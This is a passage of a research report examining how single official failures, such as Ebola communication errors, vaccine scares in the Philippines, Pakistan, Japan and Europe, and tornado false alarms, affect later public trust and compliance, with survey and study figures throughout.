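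Nobody measured trust in West Point before and after the quarantine, so its effect can only be inferred. The closest evidence is the Monrovia survey, which began 14 weeks after the cordon was lifted. By then, 68% of people in the city supported the curfew and 80% supported the ban on gatherings. Those averages could hide lasting anger in West Point, and the government had since recruited local residents to go door to door for it. Still, the shooting did not lead to general disobedience in Monrovia. ACAPS reports that in Sierra Leone, the government's order to quarantine more than a million people further damaged trust, but it gives no measurement either.

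### One failure, or decades of them?

Distrust of the Ebola response preceded both the "no cure" messages and the West Point quarantine, so neither seems to mark the moment when trust collapsed. A crowd in Guinea attacked a treatment site in April, and villagers in Sierra Leone stoned health workers in May. The 38% who took Ebola for a moneymaking lie later recalled believing this in July, a month before the quarantine. Sierra Leone's "no cure" messages were an attempt to overcome existing denial.

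The rival explanation is that people had distrusted their governments for decades, and with good reason. Tsai and colleagues trace the distrust in Liberia to autocratic rule, state violence during the civil war and corruption that went unpunished after it. When the health ministry asked for $1.5 million in emergency funds, many Liberians assumed that officials were after foreign aid again. ACAPS cites a 2013 survey by the anti-corruption group Transparency International in which more than 90% of respondents in Sierra Leone said they had to bribe officials. *The Ebola response in West Africa*, by the British research institute ODI, also looks for the causes of the failure in weaknesses that existed before the epidemic.

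The earlier example fits this account. One error cut residents' belief that their office was careful from 90% to 15%. Had they been only 20% sure at first, the same error would have cut it to about 0.5%. That is a smaller fall because a government in this position has little trust to lose, but it also has no reserve of trust to fall back on when it makes a mistake.

Long-standing distrust cannot fully explain compliance, however. By most accounts, few Liberians complied in the first months of the epidemic, and most did by December. The country's history had not changed, but people had seen the disease kill, there were more beds and ambulances, and officials had changed what they said and who said it. Although distrust did not prevent people from complying later, it made them slow to believe the first warnings, which was disastrous because the virus was spreading fastest then.

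The link between hardship and low trust was strongest among people who had seen uncollected bodies, and weakest among those who had lost a job or gone without health care. Anyone could see that collecting the bodies was the government's responsibility, whereas a lost job had many possible causes. If seeing the bodies lowered trust, one visible and repeated failure did more harm than larger losses that were harder to blame on anyone.

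### North Kivu, 2018 to 2019

During a later epidemic in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, Vinck, Pham and colleagues (2019) surveyed 961 people in North Kivu province in September 2018 for *Institutional trust and misinformation in the response to the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak*. Only 349 trusted local authorities to represent their interests, and 230 believed that the outbreak was not real. People with low trust were less willing to accept a vaccine or seek formal medical care. According to the Harvard Gazette (2019), many suspected that someone had fabricated the outbreak for financial or political gain, much as people in Monrovia had.

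*Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area* reports higher figures for the same province, with 83% of respondents trusting health workers and 85% willing to be vaccinated. Vinck and colleagues had found 61.5% and 63.3%. The two surveys did not cover the same places, but gaps of more than 20 points are still a reason not to rely heavily on any single measurement of trust in a war zone.

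People's stated willingness to be vaccinated also did not reliably predict what they did. Richardson (2019), in *On the coloniality of global public heath*, cites a survey in which 72% of unvaccinated people in the country said they would want the Ebola vaccine. Richardson reports that when teams offered it to people close to patients, the large majority refused. Richardson worked on the vaccination campaign and describes a village of more than 200 people where the team vaccinated only eight, but gives no count for the whole region.

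Richardson mainly objects that Vinck and colleagues treat mistrust as the root cause, as though the outbreak spread because people believed false things. To him, the conspiracy theories reflect real experience of colonial rule and foreign mining companies, one of which paid a local warlord. He points to a study by the economists Lowes and Montero of French colonial campaigns against sleeping sickness, in which medical teams forced people to undergo spinal taps and gave them an arsenic drug that blinded many. People in places more exposed to those campaigns trust medicine less today. If the campaigns caused this distrust, the damage has lasted for generations, but it came from years of forced treatment rather than one mistake.

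*Social resistance drives persistent transmission of Ebola virus disease* offers some support for this view. Of 670 people surveyed in eastern Congo in November 2018, only 12% denied that the disease was real, but 72% agreed with at least one statement of dissatisfaction or mistrust. Three-quarters of the respondents were students, so the figures do not represent the whole population, but they suggest that people could accept the facts about Ebola and still resent those who had come to fight it.

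History is a weaker explanation for differences between neighbouring cities. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that public knowledge about Ebola rose sharply in the city of Beni, where 82% said they would accept vaccination and new cases fell almost to zero. In Butembo, in the same province, knowledge stayed low, infection rates stayed high and only 38% would accept the vaccine. Pham credits the responders' hard work in Beni and residents' growing cooperation. The fall in cases may also have made people there more likely to believe in the vaccine.

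### The outbreak of 2026

The argument has come up again in a new outbreak, which the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared on 15 May 2026. It is caused by Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths across eight provinces as of 2 December. That is more than double the 5,794 cases and 2,786 deaths in WHO's late August bulletin, and second only to the West African epidemic.

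In May an angry crowd burned down a treatment tent in the mining town of Mongbwalu. International agencies responded with more education and correction of rumours. In allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak* (2026), the American doctor Sriram Shamasunder argues that they misread the problem. He concedes that the rumours are false but says people find them plausible because they have lived through exploitation, violence and neglect. They have also watched outsiders arrive to fight one disease after ignoring the malaria and diarrhoea that kill their children. He points to Guinea in the earlier epidemic, where families hid the sick and buried the dead at night until responders redesigned burials with the families' help. Some who then cooperated may still have doubted that Ebola was real.

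Chandler, Fairhead and colleagues (2015), in *Ebola*, had made a similar case against relying on corrections during the West African epidemic. They quote the official slogan "traditions kill", which was defensible as epidemiology but insulting to anyone who had just washed a dead parent's body. Ignorance and distrust are partly compatible explanations for non-compliance, since a history of abuse makes false rumours easier to believe. But a clear and accurate message should correct ignorance, while people who distrust the sender may reject even a perfect one.

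The 2026 outbreak is taking place in a war, so its figures cannot show how much distrust affects compliance. Africa CDC's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), a joint statement by health and aid agencies, counts more than 80 attacks on health care. In one armed attack, 66 civilians died, including three health workers, and responders lost track of more than 1,000 people exposed to the virus. Some attackers were angry residents and others were armed groups with their own aims, so the number of attacks does not measure public distrust. Two-thirds of confirmed deaths have occurred outside treatment centres. Fear of the centres may be one reason, but fighting and distance would also keep people away.

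Other figures show considerable cooperation. Responders have followed up 79% to 84% of known contacts each week, below the 95% target but high for a region where many people distrust the state. Almost 90% of registered deaths are now followed by a safe burial. By November the agencies listed Mongbwalu, where the crowd had burned the tent six months earlier, among the places where they had brought the outbreak under control.

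Officials again have to decide what to say about treatment. When Shamasunder wrote in June, Bundibugyo virus had no approved vaccine or specific treatment, so the statement that kept families at home in 2014 was again accurate. By December, 3,512 people had recovered, and a message that omits them could mislead people in the same way.

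## How long does the damage last when a vaccine programme fails?

The Ebola epidemics struck countries where many people had distrusted the government for decades, so we cannot use them to measure the damage from a single failure. Vaccine programmes provide better evidence because their failures often have a known date, health ministries count doses before and after it, and parents who lose trust can stay away from the clinic. None of the failures below involved AI, and most concerned a product that people feared. An AI error in crisis communication would usually be a false statement, which an authority can correct faster than it can replace a vaccine.

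### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

In April 2016 the Philippine health department began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne virus that can kill. In November 2017 its maker, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could make a later infection worse in people who had never had dengue. By then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* cites an estimate that 80 to 85% of the targeted children had already had dengue. If so, the vaccine raised the risk for roughly 125,000 to 165,000 of these children and partly protected most of the others.

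The department suspended the programme, and many people began to blame the vaccine whenever a vaccinated child died of dengue. In January 2018 the Public Attorney's Office, the government's legal aid agency, performed autopsies on five vaccinated children. A panel of hospital experts reported in February that it had found no direct link between the deaths and the vaccine, according to a timeline from TechNet-21 (2021), a network for immunisation workers. The Public Attorney's Office still sued former health officials for rushing the programme.

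*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) compares a national survey from 2015 with one of 1,500 people in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93% to 32%, and the share who strongly agreed that they were safe fell from 82% to 21%, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's summary, *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*. The questions were about vaccines in general, so confidence also fell in vaccines that had nothing wrong with them.

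The fall looks smaller if mild agreement counts too. On that measure, Larson and colleagues found that belief that vaccines are important fell from 99.5% to 76.2%, and belief that they are safe fell from 97.3% to 65.2%. Many Filipinos had become less certain about vaccines without turning against them.

Confidence in the Philippines began to return fairly soon. In *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*, de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues (2020) combined 290 surveys from 149 countries, including six from the Philippines. They estimate that by December 2019 strong agreement among Filipinos that vaccines are safe, important and effective was about 23 points below its 2015 level on each measure. The raw surveys had shown drops of around 60 points in 2018. These figures are not fully comparable, because the 2019 estimates come from a statistical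 model with wide margins (6 to 40 points for safety). However, the model also shows belief in the importance of vaccines rising substantially from early 2018. Confidence fell by 12 to 15 points in Indonesia over the same years, so part of the Philippine decline may have had other causes.

It is much less clear how many parents refused vaccines for their children. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, published in 2025, states that vaccination rates plummeted after the scare. Official counts show first-dose measles coverage among infants falling from 79% in 2015 to 75% in 2016, 70% in 2017 and 67% in 2018, but this decline began well before Sanofi's announcement in the last weeks of 2017. Household surveys, which are usually more reliable than the country's official counts, put coverage at 80% in 2016 and 83% in 2019.

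WHO and UNICEF's *Philippines* (2026), an annual review of the country's data, estimates coverage for 2017 and 2018 by drawing a line between those two surveys, so it could have missed a sharp but short dip. WHO and UNICEF say that doubts after the dengue affair and trouble reaching remote areas may partly explain the fall in the official counts, and note that measles vaccine was out of stock for three months in 2018. The official figure rose to 75% in 2019, but the government also cut its estimate of the number of infants by 29% that year, which makes coverage look higher.

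Measles cases rose by 467% in the first eleven months of 2018 compared with a year earlier, according to an opinion piece in Rappler, a Philippine news site. The scare probably contributed, but measles also spreads among children who missed their doses in earlier years, and Fortune describes vaccination coverage as dangerously low before the scare.

Philippine policymakers interviewed for *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery* described years of work to rebuild confidence after the Dengvaxia affair. The pandemic makes changes in vaccination coverage after 2019 hard to attribute to Dengvaxia. WHO and UNICEF's estimate of measles coverage fell to 64% in 2021, returned to 81% in 2023 and dropped to 72% in 2025, when the programme was out of stock for ten months. Supply shortages now look like a bigger obstacle than lingering distrust from 2017.

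### A sham vaccination drive in Pakistan

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a local doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive there, hoping to collect DNA from children in the compound. The health workers he hired did not know its real purpose, and Pakistan's health authorities had not agreed to it. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the ruse on 11 July.

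The Pakistani Taliban had long preached that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. Now they could point to a real plot, and they issued religious edicts warning that vaccinators might be spies.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2021) measured what happened next using difference-in-differences. It compared babies born before and after the news, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties in the 2008 election. Parents in districts with strong Islamist support were more likely to hear the Taliban's claims and to believe them. Most Pakistani children who get a first polio dose get it within three months of birth, so the parents of a child born in 2010 had usually decided before the story broke.

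To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose the share of vaccinated babies falls from 50% to 48% in districts with little Islamist support, and from 40% to 30% in districts with a lot. The 2-point drop represents changes that affected all districts, such as a vaccine shortage. Subtracting it from the 10-point drop leaves 8 points, which is the estimated effect of the news and the propaganda. This estimate is valid only if vaccination rates in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had among children born before the news.

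The sample covered 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. For each standard deviation of extra Islamist support, vaccination against polio fell by 5.8 percentage points, and vaccination against measles and against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus each fell by 5.4 points. Those are relative falls of 12 to 20%. The relative fall was 23 to 39% between a district near the bottom of the range of Islamist support and one near the top. Polio vaccination fell about 3 points more among girls than among boys, as one would expect if parents believed the rumour about sterilisation. Polio cases rose by about 0.8 per district for each standard deviation of support, nearly doubling the average.

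Vaccination fell mainly because fewer parents wanted it. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann checked whether vaccinators had stopped coming, but administrative records showed no difference between districts in the number of vaccination campaigns, and adding those records to the analysis hardly changed the results. Parents in the affected districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a qualified doctor and more likely to use spiritualists, homeopaths or traditional birth attendants.

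The figures have two limits. They count only doses that an interviewer could verify on a vaccination card, which covered 42% of children for polio. When asked, 3.6% of parents said they had not vaccinated their child against polio, and that share was lower in the later survey. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann reasonably distrust such answers, but some children without a recorded dose may have had polio drops from a visiting team. The method also measures only the gap between districts, so it would not have detected the effect of the news if it had put off parents equally across the country.

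The gap in vaccination lasted about a year. Babies born around the time of the disclosure were consistently less likely to have a recorded dose, but the effect weakened for those born after mid-2012. By then, vaccinators had begun carrying religious texts and videos that supported vaccination and working with local clerics, which may explain the improvement. The harm continued through a campaign of attacks that began in July 2012 and killed seventy health workers.

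### Japan's long pause on the HPV vaccine

Japan began funding vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of almost all cervical cancer, in 2010. Coverage among girls aged 12 to 16 reached 70 to 80%. In March 2013 a leading newspaper reported on a teenager who had trouble walking and doing arithmetic after her vaccination. Other papers followed, parents formed a victims' group, and videos of girls with uncontrolled movements circulated widely. A government committee examined the cases in May and found no sign that the vaccine was responsible, but in June the government suspended its active recommendation.

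The vaccine stayed free and in the national programme, but coverage fell below 1% within a year. In December 2013 the committee classified the symptoms as unrelated to the vaccine and came close to restoring the recommendation, but hostile headlines and pressure from the victims' group stopped it. The same thing happened repeatedly, and the recommendation did not return until April 2022. By 2024, coverage had reached only 39% (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*, 2026).

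The fall in Japan's HPV vaccination is the largest and longest of the cases considered here, but it is poor evidence that the public stopped trusting the government. Even parents who trusted the ministry completely had good reason to wait once it stopped recommending the vaccine. *Overcoming HPV Vaccine Hesitancy in Japan* also dates the fall to the months after the suspension. Much of it may have come from parents following a bad official decision rather than fearing the vaccine, but Japan has no comparison group that could separate the two.

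Other places had similar scares about the HPV vaccine, and investigators found no harm from the vaccine in any of them. The table shows Ellingson and colleagues' figures for coverage with at least one dose.

| Place | Before the fall | Lowest point | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | about 95% | 47% (2016) | 89% |
| Ireland | above 85% | 55% (2016) | 73% |
| Japan | 70–80% | below 1% (within a year of June 2013) | 39% |
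| Colombia | above 90% | 6% (2016) | 60% |
| Acre, Brazil | 100% | 42% (2023) | 46% |

Vaccination coverage can collapse even when the vaccine is still recommended. This happened in Colombia, where Ellingson and colleagues record no suspension of the recommendation. The scare there began in one small town, where more than 500 girls reported fainting and breathlessness. The number of cases grew as reporters, politicians and health officials arrived.

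Only Denmark had returned to its old level of uptake by 2025. Its government and cancer society ran a national campaign from 2017 to 2019 that relied heavily on the stories of women who had had cervical cancer. Ireland ran a similar campaign in the same years. Uptake rose during both campaigns, though neither country can show how much of it would have recovered anyway as the media lost interest.

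Vaccination coverage can return to normal while girls who missed their turn remain unprotected, because a new group reaches the age for vaccination each year. In Denmark, one modelling study attributes more than 26,000 missed vaccinations to the periods of hostile media coverage. For Japan, modelling projects an eventual 5,000 additional deaths from cervical cancer.

The seven countries make vaccine scares in general look more damaging than they are. Ellingson and colleagues looked for places where a scare had disrupted vaccination, so they left out Britain, which had a scare but no disruption. They also relied on the recollections of local experts, who had all worked with the vaccination programmes and may have overrated their own campaigns.

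### The AstraZeneca pauses

In March 2021 doctors in several European countries reported 30 cases of blood clots among about 5 million recipients of the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. By 16 March, 17 EU states had suspended the vaccine, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Two days later the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that its benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed within about a week. Scientists have since linked the vaccine to very rare clots combined with low platelet counts, so the concern was justified.

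Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, found no clear evidence that the pause reduced uptake, although many experts had warned that it would damage public confidence at the worst possible time. They compared 19 countries that paused with 9 that did not, using the same method as the Pakistan study. The pause was associated with a fall of about half a percentage point in the share of adults who had received a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine, and 1.5 points in the share who had received two. For the AstraZeneca vaccine alone, it was associated with a rise of about half a point in first doses and almost no change in second doses. None of these four differences was distinguishable from zero.

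The comparison was imprecise because it covered only 28 countries. The published figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way for first doses, so the study could have missed a moderate loss. Jain and Lorgelly also left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed the vaccine, and followed the other countries only until early May. People in countries that kept using the vaccine could read the same news about clots, so the study tests the effect of the official decision to pause and provides little evidence about the effect of the clots themselves.

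In a poll taken during the pauses, people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe than safe, which had not been the case before. But they could get other vaccines, and most people stayed with the vaccination programme. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites research showing that the suspension led Italians to switch to the Pfizer vaccine, especially in regions where people had searched online for side effects.

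### The Cutter incident

The polio vaccine programme survived the most physically harmful of these failures. In April 1955 American regulators, under political pressure, licensed Jonas Salk's vaccine within a day of its trial results, and manufacturers distributed it widely within two weeks. The vaccine was supposed to contain only killed virus, but Cutter Laboratories, a small family-owned company in California, released several batches that contained some live virus.

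About 120,000 children received the live virus. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that 70,000 of them developed mild polio, 200 were permanently disabled and ten died. The error had several causes. Manufacturers did not fully understand the process for killing the virus, according to *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of a history by the vaccine scientist Paul Offit. The Swedish researcher Sven Gard had presented evidence that the process was unreliable, but Salk had not changed it. The batches had passed the required safety tests.

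The authorities had Cutter's vaccine withdrawn on 27 April, soon after cases began to rise. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* states that vaccination rates then dropped significantly around the world. There is less evidence on the size and length of that drop than for the modern cases, but it cannot have lasted long in the United States. Reported polio cases there fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957, which would have been very unlikely if large numbers of parents had kept refusing the vaccine. *Vaccine Hesitancy* credits the visible fall in polio with strengthening public acceptance of vaccines in general.

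Vaccine from a second manufacturer, Wyeth Laboratories, caused 37 cases of polio, and the report on them remained confidential. The secrecy may have protected public confidence in 1955, but it also kept doctors and parents from learning of a danger and left the failure for someone to uncover later.

### Why some losses lasted longer

The harm a vaccine causes is a poor guide to how long the damage to its programme lasts. Cutter's polio vaccine killed and disabled children, but the polio programme recovered. Investigators found no harm from the HPV vaccine in Japan, but coverage there was still about half its old level after eleven years.

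Deceit does not explain the differences well either. The measured effect of the ruse in Pakistan began to fade within about a year, although it should have lasted longest given that people in laboratory studies find integrity failures hard to forgive. The effect may have faded because the deceiver was a foreign spy agency, so Pakistani vaccinators could dissociate themselves from it. The damage may last longer when medical authorities themselves deceive people. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite research by the economists Alsan and Wanamaker on the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. After the study became public, Black men living near Tuskegee used doctors less.

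The speed of the official response probably mattered, and the best evidence comes from two Brazilian states in 2014. Eleven girls in Bertioga, in São Paulo state, reported headaches, fainting and paralysed legs after HPV vaccination. Neurologists and psychiatrists examined them promptly and concluded that the symptoms had a psychological cause. All the girls recovered, and coverage in the state held up. In Acre, dozens of girls reported similar symptoms, but the health ministry did not commission an investigation until 2019. The investigation reached the same conclusion, which many of the girls' mothers rejected. Coverage in Acre fell by more than half, though the slow response may not be the only reason, because Acre is also much poorer than São Paulo and had more cases.

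Officials also handled the vaccines differently. The European pauses had a clear purpose and ended in about a week with a published verdict. Japan's suspension began after its own experts had found no problem, so a safety finding could not easily end it. Parents could reasonably infer that the ministry knew something it had not disclosed.

Existing distrust made some people more receptive to bad news. In Pakistan, vaccination hardly changed in the districts with the least support for Islamist parties. But high trust gave the Philippines little protection. It ranked among the ten countries most confident in vaccines in 2015 and no higher than 70th in 2019. The earlier worked example, in which a strong reputation reduced the damage from an error, doesn't account for politicians and prosecutors keeping the error in the news for months.

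Fear of the disease may have mattered more than any of this. Parents in 1955 had seen children in iron lungs, and Europeans in 2021 were living through a pandemic, so refusing a vaccine carried an obvious and immediate risk. HPV causes cancer decades later, so a parent who puts off that vaccination notices no ill effect. If this is right, an error during a hurricane would reduce compliance less than the same error in a campaign for routine vaccination. Substitutes also help sustain compliance. Americans could still get polio vaccine from other companies, and later an oral vaccine. But there are about as many explanations as cases, so nobody can say how much each one contributed.

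### Spillover to other vaccines and services

Pakistan provides the clearest field evidence of spillover. The sham drive used hepatitis B vaccine, but parents also turned away from vaccines against other diseases and from doctors. In Denmark, the HPV scare also reduced uptake of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, according to research that Ellingson and colleagues cite.

In the Philippines, the spillover reached health services that involved no vaccine. Parents in the city of Zamboanga refused deworming tablets for their children in January 2018, and the health department told the German broadcaster DW that even its eye tests had suffered, though it did not say by how much. *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit* records a 2025 talk in which the Singaporean doctor Hoe Nam Leong argued that Dengvaxia had also reduced uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines, Malaysia,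 Indonesia and Vietnam. His claim is hard to verify because COVID-19 vaccines had their own controversies.

The AstraZeneca study found no evidence that the pause put people off COVID-19 vaccines in general. Total uptake did not fall detectably behind in the countries that paused.

### Politics and the media

Few of these effects came from the original failure alone. Other countries responded to Sanofi's announcement by changing their guidelines and labels. Larson told the American broadcaster VOA that politicians in the Philippines saw a chance to attack the previous government, which had bought the vaccine. The Public Attorney's Office sued former officials including Kenneth Hartigan-Go, one of Larson's co-authors, so he was not a detached observer of the politics. Still, the contrast with other countries supports the paper's argument that the announcement alone would have done less damage.

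Danish newspapers published 140 negative articles about the HPV vaccine in 2014 and 1,329 in 2015, when a television documentary featured young women who believed the vaccine had made them ill. Uptake fell as the coverage grew. The timing is consistent with journalists either creating the fear or responding to fear that was already spreading.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann tried to separate the effect of the news from that of the propaganda. Pakistan's mainstream newspapers and television reported the ruse in detail but generally supported vaccination. Vaccination fell most where people got their news from clerics, relatives and local gatherings rather than from these outlets, particularly where many of those who relied on clerics also supported the Taliban. This suggests that the facts alone were not enough to put parents off. However, the survey behind this comparison dates from 2013, after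 the disclosure, so the scandal may itself have changed which sources people trusted.

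## Do people ignore the next warning after a false alarm?

A tornado warning may give a family ten minutes, so even a short hesitation can kill. Many forecasters fear that each false alarm will make people hesitate longer, until they ignore a warning that turns out to be real. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect, after Aesop's fable.

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings in the laboratory experiments behind his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened people with a painful shock and then cancelled it. In one version, participants received three warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any point before the shock was due. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. The science magazine Nautilus reports that every false alarm lowered the credibility of the warnings.

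The experiments show that false alarms can damage credibility, but they are a poor guide to how much damage occurs outside a laboratory, because participants waiting for a shock know only what the experimenter tells them. People in a storm can look at the sky, ring a neighbour or hear that a tornado hit the next county, and any of these may persuade them that the warning was reasonable.

### The price of fewer false alarms

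Forecasters sort their decisions into four outcomes.

| | Danger arrives | Danger does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning issued** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning issued** | Missed warning | Correct silence |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that prove false, or false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms). For American tornado warnings, the ratio is about three in four. A warning counts as false if no tornado touches down inside the warned area while the warning is in effect, even if one passes a mile outside the boundary.

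Forecasters could reduce false alarms by warning only when they are more certain, but they would then miss more tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how American forecasters raised their threshold for warning, which produced fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes. Better forecasts, which AI models may provide, can reduce both errors at once.

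If everyone obeyed every warning, the best threshold for issuing one would depend only on the harm done by taking precautions (C) and the harm done by being caught unprepared (L). Precautions are worth taking when the probability of the danger exceeds C ÷ L. If a needless evacuation does one-fiftieth of the harm of staying in a flood, officials should order an evacuation once the chance of a flood reaches 2%, and 49 out of 50 orders at that threshold will be false alarms. If the cry wolf hypothesis is right, this rule may fail, because the false alarms could leave too few people willing to obey when a flood does come.

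LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes an experiment on this problem, later published with the psychologist Susan Joslyn. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so the best threshold for salting was a 20% chance of freezing. Most participants saw advice from a computer program, which recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on their group. Temperatures fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. The table shows the results for each threshold, with missed freezes and total costs calculated from LeClerc's counts.

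| Threshold | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Missed freezes | Cost of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

LeClerc analysed the choices of 354 students. The fewer false alarms they saw, the more they trusted the advice, with average ratings rising from 2.33 out of 6 at the 10% threshold to 2.76 at the 40% threshold. LeClerc measured compliance by comparing each group's choices with those of students who received no advice, so a score of 1.00 meant that the advice had made no difference. The score rose from 1.05 at the 10% threshold to 1.16 at 20% and 1.17 at 30%, but fell to 1.00 at 40%, where trust was highest.

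Missed freezes may explain this. The score also covers advice not to salt the roads, and students who had paid several $5,000 penalties on nights that were supposed to be safe had good reason to start salting anyway.

Stating the chance of a freeze worked better than changing the threshold. At the 20% threshold, adding the probability to the advice raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. Without probabilities, students at the 30% threshold did not differ significantly from those at 20% in trust, compliance or decision quality. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports a similar benefit for tornadoes. In two experiments, people who saw the probability of a tornado understood the danger better and trusted the forecast more than people who saw only the outline of the warned area.

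### What happens in places with many false alarms

Students salting imaginary roads risk a few dollars. Tornado researchers have instead compared real places where false alarms are more and less common.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used American records from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, after allowing for the tornado's strength, the length of advance warning and other factors. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

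These are large effects on casualties, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe what residents did when they heard the warning. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, such as weaker buildings. Simmons and Sutter also found that longer warning times saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not cut casualties just by accepting shorter warning times in exchange for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

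Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, examined how warning errors might lead to deaths. In a large regional survey, people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter in a hypothetical tornado. Ripberger and colleagues matched the answers to official records and found that people's views of accuracy partly reflected the actual errors where they lived. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust. But the survey measured only what people said they would do.

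For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned people in 17 places between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month of a tornado or tornado warning, and completed 804 interviews about what people had done. For each extra percentage point in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action fell by about 2%, which amounts to 18% for a ten-point difference. If 80% of people acted in one county, about 77% would act in a similar county with a ratio ten points higher. The odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell by 39% for every ten points.

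Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, with good reason. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and older people and women were overrepresented. The false alarm ratio was also calculated for whole counties, so despite the 804 interviews, there were only 17 places to compare. Other differences between those places could have produced the pattern.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found in *Cry Wolf Effect* that neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether its residents said they had acted on a past tornado alert. They ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016 and matched the answers to five years of county records.

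The null result is unlikely to be due to the study being too small. The published figures imply that a ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio changed the odds of acting by between a 6% fall and a 15% rise. That range excludes the 18% fall in the telephone interviews, although those interviews are also consistent with a fall of only 6 or 7%. The effect may therefore be small, or it may vary between regions. False alarm ratios were high almost everywhere in the Southeast, averaging about 87%, and residents may have stopped reacting to differences at that level.

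Lim and colleagues also asked how false alarms affected people's attitudes. About 58% agreed that after a false alarm they were more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they became more critical of warnings and 55% said they would look for more information before acting. Some people must have agreed with more than one statement. Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. People who did not act cited a belief that the storm was no threat about three times as often as doubt about the alert's accuracy. Another fifth cited earlier experience, which could include false alarms.

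The evidence for hurricanes is more reassuring. LeClerc cites a 1991 review that found most people who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again. But a hurricane approaches over days, and residents can follow its path on television and see for themselves how close it came.

### Errors that nobody notices

Most Americans don't know how often tornado warnings are false, unlike the villagers in the cry wolf story, who all know that the boy lied. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, 65% chose 1 or 2, although most of the areas had an official false alarm ratio above 50%. Lim and colleagues found that people estimated the ratio at 39% on average, less than half the actual figure, and that people in counties with more false alarms did not give higher estimates.

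Nobody notifies residents that a warning was false, and many residents judge the forecasters generously. In the telephone interviews, 41% of people defined a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% defined it as a warning issued without good cause, and a few of them spoke of being lied to. About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

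Trainor and colleagues found no significant link between people's own estimates of false alarms and whether they took protective action. Lim and colleagues found that people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to act, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely both notice false alarms and take shelter. If false alarms do reduce compliance, conscious distrust may not be the main reason. Families may stop going to the basement after several false alarms without deciding that the forecasters are unreliable.

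This also limits how far tornado research applies to a notorious mistake, such as a false missile alert sent to a whole state. Most false tornado warnings never become widely known as errors, but an alert like that does.

### Is a higher threshold worth it?

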